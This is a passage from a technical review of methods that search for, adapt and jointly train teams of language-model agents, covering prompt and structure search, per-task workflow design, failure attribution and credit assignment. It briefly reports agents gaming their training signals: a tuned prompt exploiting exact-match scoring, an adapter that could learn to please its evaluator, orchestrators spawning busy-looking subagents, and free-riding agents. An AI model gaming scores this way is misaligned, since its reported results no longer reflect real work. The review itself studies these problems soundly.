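After 30 rounds with GPT-4 as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 running the designs, the best design scored 79.4 on a reading test, against 65.8 for the best of seven hand-written designs. On mathematics it scored 53.4% against 39.0%. The gaps on general knowledge (69.6% against 65.9%) and science (34.6% against 31.6%) were about as large as the margins of error. A method that rewrote only the prompt reached 69.1 on reading and 30.6% on mathematics, so most of the gain on those tests came from changing the program. But Hu and colleagues scored designs on performance alone, which favors designs that call the model many times over those that call it once.

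*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the general form of this loop, including a rule for choosing which earlier designs the meta agent sees. AFlow (2024) organises the earlier designs as a tree, where each point is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit to its code. The program picks a workflow, usually but not always a high-scoring one. A language model then edits it, using a record of which earlier edits to that workflow helped and which did harm. The program runs the new workflow on validation tasks several times to average out luck and stores the result in the tree. At the end, it keeps the workflow with the best score. AFlow improves existing workflows in small steps, whereas the ADAS meta agent writes a new program each time.

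In *MASPOB*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran AFlow with GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks in question answering, programming and mathematics. AFlow averaged 78.5%, compared with 68.6% for a single model call and 74.5% for the better of two methods that tune one agent's prompt. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Why prompts and links have to change together

Prompting the reviewer to compare the patch with the test results is useless if the reviewer never receives the results. A new link between agents can also do harm if the receiving agent has no instructions for using what it receives. Prompts also depend on each other. Suppose the tester sends its full log and the team fixes 60% of bugs. A new tester prompt calls for a short list of failures instead, and a new reviewer prompt includes instructions for checking such a list.

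| | Old reviewer prompt | New reviewer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old tester prompt | 60% | 58% |
| New tester prompt | 55% | 68% |

A search that changes one prompt at a time and keeps only improvements would reject both new prompts and never reach the 68%. GPTSwarm's separate procedure for improving prompts rests on the assumption that it is enough to change each prompt while holding the others fixed.

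Multi-Agent System Search, the method in *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025), first tunes the prompts inside each small building block, then searches for a structure using the tuned blocks, and finally tunes all the prompts again within the chosen structure. The search therefore doesn't reject a structure merely because its agents had poor prompts. On shared tasks, the method scored 8% higher than GPTSwarm in mathematics and 6% higher in programming. Zhou and colleagues found that GPTSwarm's link search mainly removed links from a fully connected team, which made the team cheaper to run, while most of their own method's gain came from prompts.

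Hong and colleagues keep the structure fixed, because organisations such as hospitals and auditors often can't change a workflow without a new safety or compliance review. Their method, MASPOB, chooses one prompt per agent from a list of candidates. Because the prompts depend on one another, it learns to predict the score of a whole combination.

1. The program runs the team with a few random combinations and records their scores on validation tasks.
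2. It trains a graph neural network on the results. The network has one node per agent, holding a numerical summary of that agent's prompt, and passes information along the workflow's links. What it computes for the reviewer therefore depends on the tester's prompt too.
3. For each agent in turn, it picks the prompt with the highest value of μ + ασ. Here μ is the predicted score, and σ is larger for combinations unlike those already tried.
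4. It runs the team with the chosen prompts, adds the result to its data, retrains the network and repeats. After 50 evaluations it keeps the combination with the best validation score.

The third step still goes through one agent at a time, so it could miss a pair like the one in the table. But it compares predictions instead of running the team, and the σ term favours combinations that the program hasn't tried. Hong and colleagues compared this shortcut with a search through every combination to see how much accuracy it loses. On one question-answering benchmark, the full search scored 75.7% and took 8,801 seconds, while the shortcut scored 75.4% and took 16 seconds.

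MASPOB averaged 80.6% on the six benchmarks, 2.1 points above AFlow and 1.7 above MIPRO, a prompt search that doesn't use the team's structure. Each method had 50 evaluations. When Hong and colleagues replaced MASPOB's graph network with an ordinary network that ignores the links between agents, the average fell to 78.3%, slightly below both rivals. MASPOB's whole lead therefore came from knowing which agents send output to which. Adding more agents didn't help, as MASPOB averaged 84.0% on three of the benchmarks with teams of two or three agents and 82.0% with teams of seven or eight.

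### When tuned prompts make a team worse

Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, measured how much prompt tuning helps in different structures. They ran each of nine benchmarks in reasoning, programming and tool use with a single agent and with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work in parallel and vote. A sequential team passes its work down a chain, and a centralised team has an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other before they combine their answers. All agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with its extended reasoning switched off. To tune the prompts, a larger model read the logs of failed attempts and rewrote one agent's prompt at a time. API-Bank, in the table, tests whether agents call the right software function with the right inputs.

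| Structure | API-Bank, before and after tuning | Average change on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% → 79% | +4.2 points |
| Independent | 74% → 76% | −0.5 |
| Sequential | 61% → 70% | +0.5 |
| Centralised | 77% → 72% | +1.6 |
| Decentralised | 65% → 68% | +2.3 |

The same tuning method raised the sequential team's score by 9 points and lowered the centralised team's by 5. The sequential team still scored 7 points below the untuned single agent. A later section describes searched workflows that also score below a single agent. The API-Bank scores are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test tasks, so the 5-point drop could be luck. A fall from 76% to 60% among independent agents on mathematics is harder to explain as luck.

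Part of the explanation is overfitting: the prompts suited the sample tasks better than they suited new ones. Bai and Shi tuned each team on 25 tasks and kept the new prompts only if they beat the old ones on 25 others. With so few tasks, one extra correct answer is enough to accept a change. So even the teams that lost points on the final test had improved in validation with the same prompts. Across the four kinds of team and nine benchmarks, scores rose in 16 cases, stayed the same in 12 and fell in 8. One tuned prompt instructs an agent to write "Cincinnati metropolitan area" instead of "Cincinnati", because the benchmark accepts only an exact match with its answer key. This may earn points on the benchmark, but it doesn't help the agent find facts.

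Some of the largest gains also came from weak starting points. On BFCL, another function-calling test, tuning raised a sequential team's score from 60% to 84%. A sequential team that Bai and Shi built in different software started at 84% and fell to 80% after tuning.

Team size and message format also affected the gain from tuning on the two benchmarks where Bai and Shi varied them. The average gain was 2.4 points with two agents and 0.6 with four, but teams of eight lost 0.9 points and teams of ten lost 2.1. Making agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing freely raised the gain from 1.6 to 4.3 points, but teams using the form started from a lower score and finished at 22.1%, compared with 22.8% for teams writing freely. With a second tuning method, teams using the form finished higher, at 24.1% compared with 21.3%.

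### Choosing a model for each role

The searches so far run every agent in a team on the same model. That may waste money, since an agent that only formats the final answer doesn't need the strongest one. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (October 2026), Cai, Xian and colleagues choose a prompt and a model for each role together. Their system, UniMASO, chooses from five models, ranging from Qwen3.5-4B to the far more expensive DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

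For each agent, a language model reads logs of the team's work and proposes new prompts. A judge model compares the result of each proposal with the current version in three respects: how well the agent does its own job, how the change affects the next agent's output, and how good the team's final answer is. A weighted average of these gives a preference U, where 0.5 means no difference. If η is the new cost divided by the old cost, UniMASO pursues the proposal only if

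U × η^(−0.2) > 0.5.

A proposal with U = 0.55 passes if it raises the cost by 20% (0.55 × 0.96 = 0.53) but fails if it doubles the cost (0.55 × 0.87 = 0.48). The system scores each pair of prompt and model the same way. Because changes that work separately may clash, it then reconsiders the prompts and models of the whole team, using records of what succeeded and failed in earlier rounds.

On five benchmarks, a centralised team tuned by UniMASO averaged 70.4%. The best team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for every role, with prompts tuned by an earlier method called MASPO, averaged 69.8% and cost almost seven times as much to run. UniMASO would be slightly behind without one mathematics benchmark, where it scored 82.4% against 78.1%, but its team cost less on all five. A single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with a tuned prompt cost about the same as the UniMASO team and averaged 68.3%, about 2 points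 lower.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether prompts and models need to be chosen together. When they tuned the prompts first and assigned models afterwards, the average fell to 66.4% and the running cost doubled. They suggest that a prompt tuned for one model may not suit the model later assigned to that role.

The size of that effect is uncertain, because small changes in settings also had large effects. For example, retrieving three past records of each type instead of two raised the running cost by 84% and lowered the score slightly. Cai and colleagues compared such settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results. The settings behind those results scored highest in almost every comparison, so the main figures are somewhat inflated. The one exception was that a fourth round of tuning scored 0.16 points higher than the three rounds they used. The system also practised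 on questions from the evaluation sets, though without their answers. This seems to have mattered less, since practising on a different set of mathematics problems lowered its score by 1.2 points on one benchmark and raised it by 0.2 on another.

### What a search costs and how long its result lasts

A search pays for itself once the savings from using the new team exceed the cost of finding it. The number of tasks needed is

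search cost / saving per task.

Cai and colleagues measure cost in tokens weighted by each model's price. By this measure, the search for all five benchmarks cost 206 million. Running the resulting teams once through the benchmarks cost 155 million, compared with 923 million for untuned teams that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro throughout. The savings would therefore cover the search after about a quarter of one pass. However, the 206 million covers the models that propose and judge changes, and appears to leave out the cost of running the teams on sample tasks. The resulting teams also save almost nothing compared with a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent, so a user who would otherwise run one agent would be paying for the search to get a higher score.

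The calculation also depends on how long the team stays in use. If a better model replaces the old one after a few months, the developers need to know whether the design found by the search still helps. Hu and colleagues tested this by taking three designs found with GPT-3.5 and running them on other models. The search had used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids.

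| Design | GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written design for each model | 8.0% | 6.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 38.7% |
| Hierarchical Committee | 13.3% | 8.3% | 32.3% | 39.7% |
| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7% | 9.7% | 37.0% | 48.3% |

All three designs still beat the hand-written ones on GPT-4, but their order reversed. The design that scored highest on GPT-3.5 scored lowest of the three on every other model, and on Claude Sonnet it fell just below the best hand-written design. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging and revising its own answers and so needed elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. They also picked the three designs by their scores on the test puzzles, which probably inflates the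 GPT-3.5 scores.

Repeating the search on a stronger model doesn't necessarily restore the gain. On three benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, MASPOB led MIPRO by an average of 2.7 points. When Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-32B, both methods scored higher, but the lead shrank to 0.2 points.

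## Changing the team's structure from task to task and during a task

A search like AFlow's ends with one workflow, which the team then uses for every task of that kind. But tasks of the same kind can need very different teams. Suppose half of the hotel's bug reports concern typos in confirmation emails and half concern dates. The programmer alone fixes 95% of the typos and 20% of the date bugs, at $0.20 per bug. The full team fixes 97% and 60%, at $1.00 per bug. If a dollar is again worth 0.1 of score, the values are:

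| | Typos | Date bugs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.555 |
| Full team | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.685 |
| Better choice for each bug | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.715 |

Choosing between the full team and the programmer alone for each bug beats always using either one, but it beats the full team by only 0.03. That advantage disappears if making the choice costs $0.30 per bug, or if nearly one in five date bugs goes to the programmer alone by mistake.

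Real workflows also help on some tasks and hurt on others. In *FlowSteer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini both alone and in a fixed workflow. The workflow raised its score from 61% to 70% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but lowered it on two programming benchmarks, from 65% to 61% on MBPP and from 45% to 41% on DS-1000. Each score comes from 128 tasks, so the programming losses are only five or six tasks each.

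A system can choose a team for each new task, reorganise it during the task, or change it permanently after several tasks. Changing the structure for only one task is adaptation rather than evolution, though something else may persist, such as the model that designed the structure.

### A new team for each task

A system that designs a team for each task learns a probability distribution P(G | q), which gives the chance of using structure G on task q. With θ for the designer's adjustable parameters, training maximises

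J(θ) = average of (score(G, q) − λ × cost(G, q)), with G drawn from P(G | q).

The search objective in the previous section had the same two terms but used one G for all tasks. Here G depends on q, so the designer can learn to send typos to the programmer alone and reserve the full team for dates. A higher λ pushes the designer towards smaller teams, first on the tasks where extra agents add little.

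MaAS (2025) learns a distribution of this kind and draws a team from it for each task. Other designers are language models that write the workflow. FlowReasoner, for example, writes a new workflow for each query. Developers train such models either on examples of good workflows or by reinforcement learning, using methods such as GRPO.

Only the trained designer persists after the task, not the team it produced. If the designer's weights stay fixed after release, it can keep assigning the same unsuitable team to every date-handling bug without learning from the failures.

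### Choosing a workflow at each stage

A designer that commits to a team at the start can't use what the team finds out later. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run the closest distance between the Earth and the Moon. Web search helps in the first two stages, which look up his pace and the distance, but not in the last, which is a calculation.

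EvoMAS therefore treats the choice of workflow as a series of decisions, formally a Markov decision process. The state sₜ is a written summary of progress at stage t, the action is a workflow Gₜ, and the reward comes at the end. Each stage has four steps.

1. A planner reads the summary and picks the next subtask. If the last attempt failed, it may keep the same subtask and attach a note on what went wrong.
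2. A small neural network, the adapter, builds a workflow from a fixed pool of agents.
3. The agents run, and an evaluator judges whether they have completed the subtask. The evaluator can search the web to check claims.
4. Ordinary code writes the results and the verdict into the summary for the next stage.

The adapter builds the workflow in up to three layers, and every agent in one layer sends its output to every agent in the next. For each layer, the adapter assigns each agent a probability based on the summary, then draws agents at random until their combined probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the first two agents drawn have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the layer has two agents. An agent with a probability of 0.9 will usually be the only one in its layer. The pool includes an "early exit" agent that does no work, and drawing it ends the task.

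Training uses REINFORCE, the rule that GPTSwarm applied to links. The adapter's weights move in the direction

U × sum over stages of ∇ log P(Gₜ | sₜ),

where U is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. As with the links, a correct answer also rewards choices that contributed nothing. A wrong answer changes nothing. The formula has no cost term, so a limit on stages and tool calls has to keep spending down.

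Xu and colleagues compared EvoMAS with earlier methods on GAIA (multi-step work with tools), Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions), and DeepResearcher (research questions).

| | GPT-4o alone | MaAS | EvoMAS, pool of 4 | EvoMAS, pool of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA Level 2 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 14.2% | 42.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
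| DeepResearcher | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

The test sets are tiny. The last two have ten tasks each, and the GAIA percentages are consistent with sets of 9 and 14. If those sizes are right, EvoMAS with seven agents solved 27 of 43 tasks, MaAS solved 14 and GPT-4o alone solved 12. The 13-task lead over MaAS is hard to explain by luck, but it doesn't show that changing the workflow caused it, because EvoMAS also has a planner and an evaluator with its own research tools. When Xu and colleagues kept the workflow fixed and turned on only progress tracking, scores rose. Some of the lead over MaAS may therefore come from better progress tracking. The models also date from 2024, and a current one may keep track of a plan without this help.

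On very hard tasks every attempt may fail, so U is always 0 and the adapter learns nothing. Rewarding the adapter when the evaluator approves each stage led to the first correct answers on two such sets of tasks, though each had only four validation tasks. The main experiments left this reward out because the adapter could learn to satisfy the evaluator instead of solving the task.

EvoMAS keeps the adapter's weights from task to task. The progress summary and workflows last for only one task, and the agents in the pool do not change.

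### Editing one workflow step by step

FlowSteer also responds to results, but it edits a single workflow instead of choosing a new one at each stage. A small language model designs the workflow one edit at a time. It can add, delete or replace a step, rewrite a step's prompt, or add a branch or a loop. The software that holds the workflow runs each edit and returns the result, including any errors and suggested repairs, which the model reads before making the next edit. The model can choose from twelve kinds of step, including programming, testing, reviewing and revising. Each step in the finished workflow is an agent with its own prompt.

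The leap-year bug might go like this:

1. The designer adds a programming step, which produces a patch.
2. It adds a testing step. The tests fail, because a stay from 28 February to 2 March is still one night short.
3. A review of a patch that is known to be wrong would be wasted, so the designer adds a second diagnosis step, with the patch and the test log as input. This step finds that two functions count nights and the patch corrected only one.
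4. It adds a revision step and another round of tests, which pass.
5. Only now does it add the reviewer. It then ends the design, and the completed workflow runs to produce the answer.

For a typo, the tests would pass at the second step, and the designer could skip the diagnosis.

The designer learns by GRPO while the models that carry out the steps stay frozen. An attempt earns credit for its answer only if the workflow meets structural requirements, which discourages the designer from stopping early with a trivial workflow. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that had to write the whole workflow at once. The table compares this version with the full system and AFlow. GPT-4o-mini carried out the steps in every case.

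| Benchmark | Model alone | AFlow | Written at once | Edited step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.9% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 10.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.8% | 90.6% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.8% | 83.2% | 57.8% | 84.4% |
| DS-1000 (programming) | 45.3% | 53.9% | 41.4% | 58.6% |

The benefit of designing a workflow for each task evidently came from seeing the results of each edit. Without that feedback, the version that wrote its workflow in one pass did worse than AFlow on all three programming benchmarks, and worse than the model alone on two of them. Even with feedback, the lead over AFlow was small on MBPP and HumanEval, so a good workflow found in advance may be enough for short programming exercises. On AIME, the full system solved eight problems and AFlow solved four, but the set has only 30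 problems.

The designer also worked with models it hadn't trained with. After training with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's average over twelve benchmarks from 78.4% to 87.2%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 58.3% to 72.4%. The lower figure in each pair is for the model answering directly, which uses much less computation than a workflow. (A later section compares teams and single agents at equal cost.)

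Only the designer is kept from one task to the next. It builds a new workflow for each task, so the lesson about the two functions that count nights is lost by the time the next date bug comes up.

### Creating agents on demand

EvoMAS and FlowSteer assemble teams from parts that people have prepared. In an agent swarm, the orchestrator also creates the agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator creates subagents during the task and the subagents can work at the same time. The orchestrator specifies each subagent's role, model and tools, and the information it needs.

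The Chinese company Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model by reinforcement learning to work this way. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These figures measure the swarm's maximum size, not how much it improves performance. An orchestrator could earn credit in training for creating subagents that look busy but don't get the job done any sooner. Moonshot's training signal, called critical steps, penalises this false parallelism. The skill of dividing work stays in the orchestrator's weights after a task ends, but each set of subagents exists for only one task.

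### Revising skills and structure together

*SkillMAS* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the changes that the other systems throw away. The paper argues that a team's skills and structure should change together. As agents collect more skills, picking the right one gets harder, and a team may need a new specialist to take over some of them. But a new specialist is of little use without skills suited to its job.

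The system works in rounds, and the models' weights never change. After each batch of tasks it updates a success estimate Q for every skill and every agent, separately for each type of task:

new Q = Q + (R − Q)/(1 + N).

R is 1 if the team succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of earlier updates. The estimate is a running average, so if the team used a leap-year skill in four tasks and succeeded in three, the skill's estimate is 0.75. A skill receives credit only if an agent named it or followed its steps, because agents often retrieve skills that they never use. The rule is cruder for agents, since every agent that took part gets the same credit, whatever it contributed.

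If a failure has one clear cause in a skill, the system may then add a warning to the skill, reorder its steps, narrow the conditions for using it or split it in two. It changes the team's structure only if failures continue after such repairs and the estimates point to an overloaded or badly divided team. It can then add a specialist, merge or remove an agent, or move responsibilities between agents, but it makes at most one such change per round. People set the thresholds for each benchmark.

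On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, the number of successes rose from 102 to 126 out of 134 tasks. Half of that gain came from tasks that involve examining objects, where successes rose from 5 to 17 out of 18 after the team gained agents specialised in searching and examining. Pan and colleagues then mixed early and late versions of the two parts.

| | Original structure | Evolved structure |
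|---|---|---|
| Original skills | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| Evolved skills | 68.7% | 94.0% |

The evolved skills and the evolved structure each did harm without the other. The table shows the same pattern as the tester's and reviewer's prompts in the previous section, but with measured results. It doesn't show how well the skills would have done if they had evolved within the original structure, since they would then have adapted to it. Pan and colleagues call the experiment a stress test for this reason. They didn't repeat it with different random seeds.

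In customer service for a simulated shop, the best version used a single agent, which improved from 43 to 51 of 74 practice tasks by revising its skills. Adding a second agent to check each case beforehand cut the score to 32. A system that may change its structure therefore also needs the option of keeping it unchanged.

Skills, structure and success estimates all carry over to the next round, so SkillMAS meets the report's definition of self-evolution. Zong and colleagues cite it as an example of agents that co-evolve with their organisation. The similarly named *Skill-MAS* (2026) keeps something different, a written guide to designing teams. It runs each practice task several times and revises the guide over several rounds, while the teams it designs come and go. (A later section covers systems that train a designer together with the agents it directs.)

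### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Before a system can repair a team, it needs to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed task, which researchers call failure attribution. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) finds that most multi-agent systems can't use a diagnosis to change the team's structure, even when the diagnosis is correct.

One common definition imagines correcting a single step and leaving the team to continue from there. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), a step is a decisive error if its correction would have turned failure into success, and the root cause is the earliest decisive error:

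(i*, t*) = the agent i and step t with the smallest t for which the correction leads to success.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which no continuation could have succeeded. The two definitions can pick out different steps in the same run. Suppose the programmer patches the wrong function, the tester runs no leap-year test, and the reviewer approves the patch. The programmer is at fault under the first definition, because correcting the patch would have saved the task. The reviewer is at fault under the second, because the team could still have recovered until the approval ended the task. The tester is at fault under neither, although a better checklist for the tester might prevent the most failures in future. *ASCon* (2026) allows for this by naming several agents, steps and kinds of error in one run.

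*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that researchers measure success in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which a method picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if the step is wrong. High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve. In a run with three agents that each take ten steps, a random guess has a one in three chance of picking the right agent and a one in thirty chance of picking the right step. A method can therefore have high agent accuracy and still be poor at identifying which instruction needs to change.

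Checking a diagnosis properly would mean rerunning the task with the suspected step corrected, perhaps many times, since runs vary. Most methods instead ask a language model to find the faulty step from the log. *DCFA* (2026) describes the resulting explanations as often shallow, and worse for long logs, where people most need help. Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, attributes the problem to irrelevant material in logs and uses a lightweight model that scores each step without generating text. It identified the right step more often than the language-model methods on the Who&When benchmark, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Another approach is to train a language model to diagnose failures. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one called AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty step marked. That paper's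 test data consists of 184 failures from two systems running on GPT-4o, so it reveals little about how well these methods diagnose the mistakes of current models.

Comparing several runs of the same task can avoid the need to find a single culprit. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) presents GRSE, which has a team attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts before deciding which agent's skill to edit. If the team fixes the leap-year bug in two attempts out of four, and the tester tried a February date only in those two, the comparison points to the tester's skill, even though the programmer made the first mistake in the failed runs. GRSE must also cite the steps that support its diagnosis, and it checks the proposed edit before making it. As with GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail provides no contrast between success and failure.

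## Training several agents together

SkillMAS and GRSE change the text that agents work from but not the models' weights. Reinforcement learning can also change the weights, and in a team it can change every agent's weights at once. This causes the same two problems that arose with Potter and De Jong's cooperating populations: each agent's partners keep changing, and the shared score doesn't show which agents earned it.

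### Partners that change while an agent learns

The team's average reward, J(θ₁, …, θₙ), depends on the weights θᵢ of each agent i. Each training step moves θᵢ in the direction that would raise J if the other agents' weights stayed fixed. But when the agents train together, those weights change too. This is called non-stationarity.

Suppose 60% of the programmer's patches are wrong. A reviewer that rejects every patch is right more often than not, so training strengthens that habit. The programmer is also training, and soon only 10% of its patches are wrong. Nine out of ten rejections are now mistakes, and the reviewer has to unlearn a habit that was sensible a few hundred steps earlier.

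*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) describes a deadlock that can result when agents keep adjusting to each other. Suppose two agents have to cover two switches. Each picks the switch the other isn't heading for, so if neither commits, both keep changing course. To address this, a language model ranks each agent's actions on the assumption that its teammate will act as well as possible. The agent trains on those rankings, so it learns to work with a good partner instead of adjusting to whatever its current partner does.

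### Free-riding on a shared reward

Every agent in a team usually receives the same reward at the end, a single number R. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report that predates language-model teams, expressed doubt that a win or a loss contains enough information to work out which agents caused it.

This leads to free-riding even though idleness earns no bonus. Suppose the programmer and tester fix 60% of bugs on their own, but the reviewer is still unskilled and its objections lower the figure to 55%. Runs in which it objects score below average, so training makes objections rarer, and the reviewer ends up approving everything before it has learned to review. The 2018 report calls this the lazy agent problem, in which one agent learns a useful policy and the other stops exploring because its exploration tends to worsen the result.

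Language-model teams do the same. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined ReMA, a trained team in which one agent plans the reasoning and another carries it out. The researchers estimated each agent's contribution by how much its steps changed the reasoning that followed. They compared the trained team with an untrained one and found that, after training, the reasoning agent contributed much less than the planning agent. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

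*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that joint training often ends with the orchestrator giving most of the work to one subagent. Its survey found no method that directly rewards variety among agents in a changing swarm. The choice not to create a subagent is especially hard to judge, because there is no record of what that subagent would have done.

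### Estimating what each agent contributed

A natural remedy is to pay each agent for the difference it makes. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, does this by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. If v(S) is the score of a group S, agent i's credit is

φᵢ = average over all joining orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S is the group that joined before i. Suppose the programmer alone fixes 20% of date bugs, and the programmer and tester together fix 60%. No group without the programmer fixes anything, and the reviewer approves whatever it sees. The programmer adds 20 points if it joins before the tester and 60 if it joins after, which averages to 40. The tester adds 40 or nothing, averaging 20, and the reviewer always adds nothing. The credits sum to the team's 60.

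*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues that dividing credit this way prevents free-riding without setting the agents against one another, since an agent earns credit only by making the others more successful. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares Shapley credit with two simpler rules on a single run. Rewarding members for their own correct findings gives two of them full credit for the same finding. A team reward gives a third member, whose claims were all wrong, as much as the other two. Shapley credit splits the credit for the shared finding and penalizes each member for its own wrong claims.

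Exact Shapley credit is hard to compute because every possible group of agents needs its own runs. Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) brings Shapley credit into training with a method called SHARP, but the survey of orchestration traces leaves open whether approximations of this kind remain feasible with a hundred agents or more.

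Methods that use fewer resources estimate what would have happened without one particular contribution. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes this comparison by removing an agent, mostly using text that the team has already generated. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that removing an agent changes the conditions for the others. For example, a reviewer that gets no test report may behave in ways it wouldn't in the real team. The paper's method, C3, restores the team at a recorded decision and runs it forward again. If the booking team succeeds in three of four reruns after the tester's February test, and in one of four after a different test, the February test deserves the credit for the difference. C3 requires only a final score, but estimates from a few reruns are noisy, and more reruns take more computation.

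A designer can also change the reward. Zong and colleagues cite MAC-SPGG, a method that borrows from public-goods games in economics to discourage free-riding. A simpler option, used by the next system, is to add a separate reward for each role's job.

### Why GRPO's comparison groups break down

Training an agent requires a standard for judging whether an attempt was good. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward from several attempts at the same task, as in the earlier example of the four patches.

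GRPO also limits how far one comparison can move the model. Let ρ be an output's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and let A be its advantage. Training raises the average of

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a good output brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before.

All of this assumes that the attempts in a group answer the same prompt, but in a team the prompts soon differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the booking team tries to fix the leap-year bug four times. When the programmer revises its patch in the second round, its prompt contains its first patch and the tester's report, which differ in all four runs. One patch may need a one-line correction while another has to be rewritten from scratch. Comparing the four revisions therefore mostly measures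 how good the first patches were.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, therefore form the groups differently. Their method, AT-GRPO, works through a task in this way:

1. At each agent's turn, the model writes four candidate outputs from exactly the same prompt.
2. The program scores all four immediately and computes their advantages within that group.
3. The candidate with the highest reward becomes the agent's real output, and the next agent continues from it.

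Two agents that each sample four outputs per turn produce 32 outputs over four turns, and the four outputs in each group share a prompt. Four complete runs of the same team would also produce 32 outputs, but after the first turn no two would have the same prompt.

Each candidate's reward is α × (team reward) + (the role's own reward), with α set to 1. For a programmer and tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The programmer's own reward is its code's pass rate, and the tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. The tester's own reward makes idling less rewarding, but a trivial test would also earn that reward in full, since a correct program passes it. The method also needs a score at every turn, so it suits tasks that come with reference solutions. Because only the best candidate continues, a patch that looks bad now is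 dropped even if it would have led to a better one.

Zhao and colleagues trained two-agent teams on puzzles, programming and mathematics. Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. These are the results with Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025.

| | Plan-Path | Sokoban | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
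| Single agent, untrained | 12.0% | 9.0% | 22.8% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| Single agent, GRPO | 47.0% | 14.0% | 25.7% | 12.1% | 26.7% | 54.8% |
| Team, untrained | 71.0% | 16.0% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| Team, GRPO | 96.0% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 53.2% |
| Team, AT-GRPO, one shared model | 93.0% | 96.0% | 30.3% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 56.8% |
| Team, AT-GRPO, one model per role | 96.0% | 98.0% | 33.1% | 18.1% | 40.0% | 56.6% |

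Training with ordinary GRPO made the team worse on every coding and mathematics benchmark, as expected from the argument about mismatched prompts. AT-GRPO beat the untrained team on every benchmark, but by half a point or less on CodeContests and OlympiadBench. The paper's headline result is on planning tasks, where a trained single agent scored between 14% and 47% and the team trained with AT-GRPO scored at least 96%. The new grouping accounted for almost all of the improvement on Sokoban but little of it on Plan-Path, where the untrained team already scored 71% and ordinary GRPO raised that to 96%.

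A smaller experiment on Plan-Path is better evidence for training the agents together. With Qwen3 1.7B, a single untrained agent scored 5%. Zhao and colleagues trained the two roles separately, which brought them to 11.0% and 14.5% on their own, and to only 16.0% when they worked as a team. Trained together, the same two roles scored 96.0%. One of them had learned to write search algorithms and the other to check the results and correct the final list of moves. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two models, the score fell to 6.0%. The roles had become so specialised that neither model could do the other's job. (A later section covers agents that depend too heavily on the partners they trained with.)

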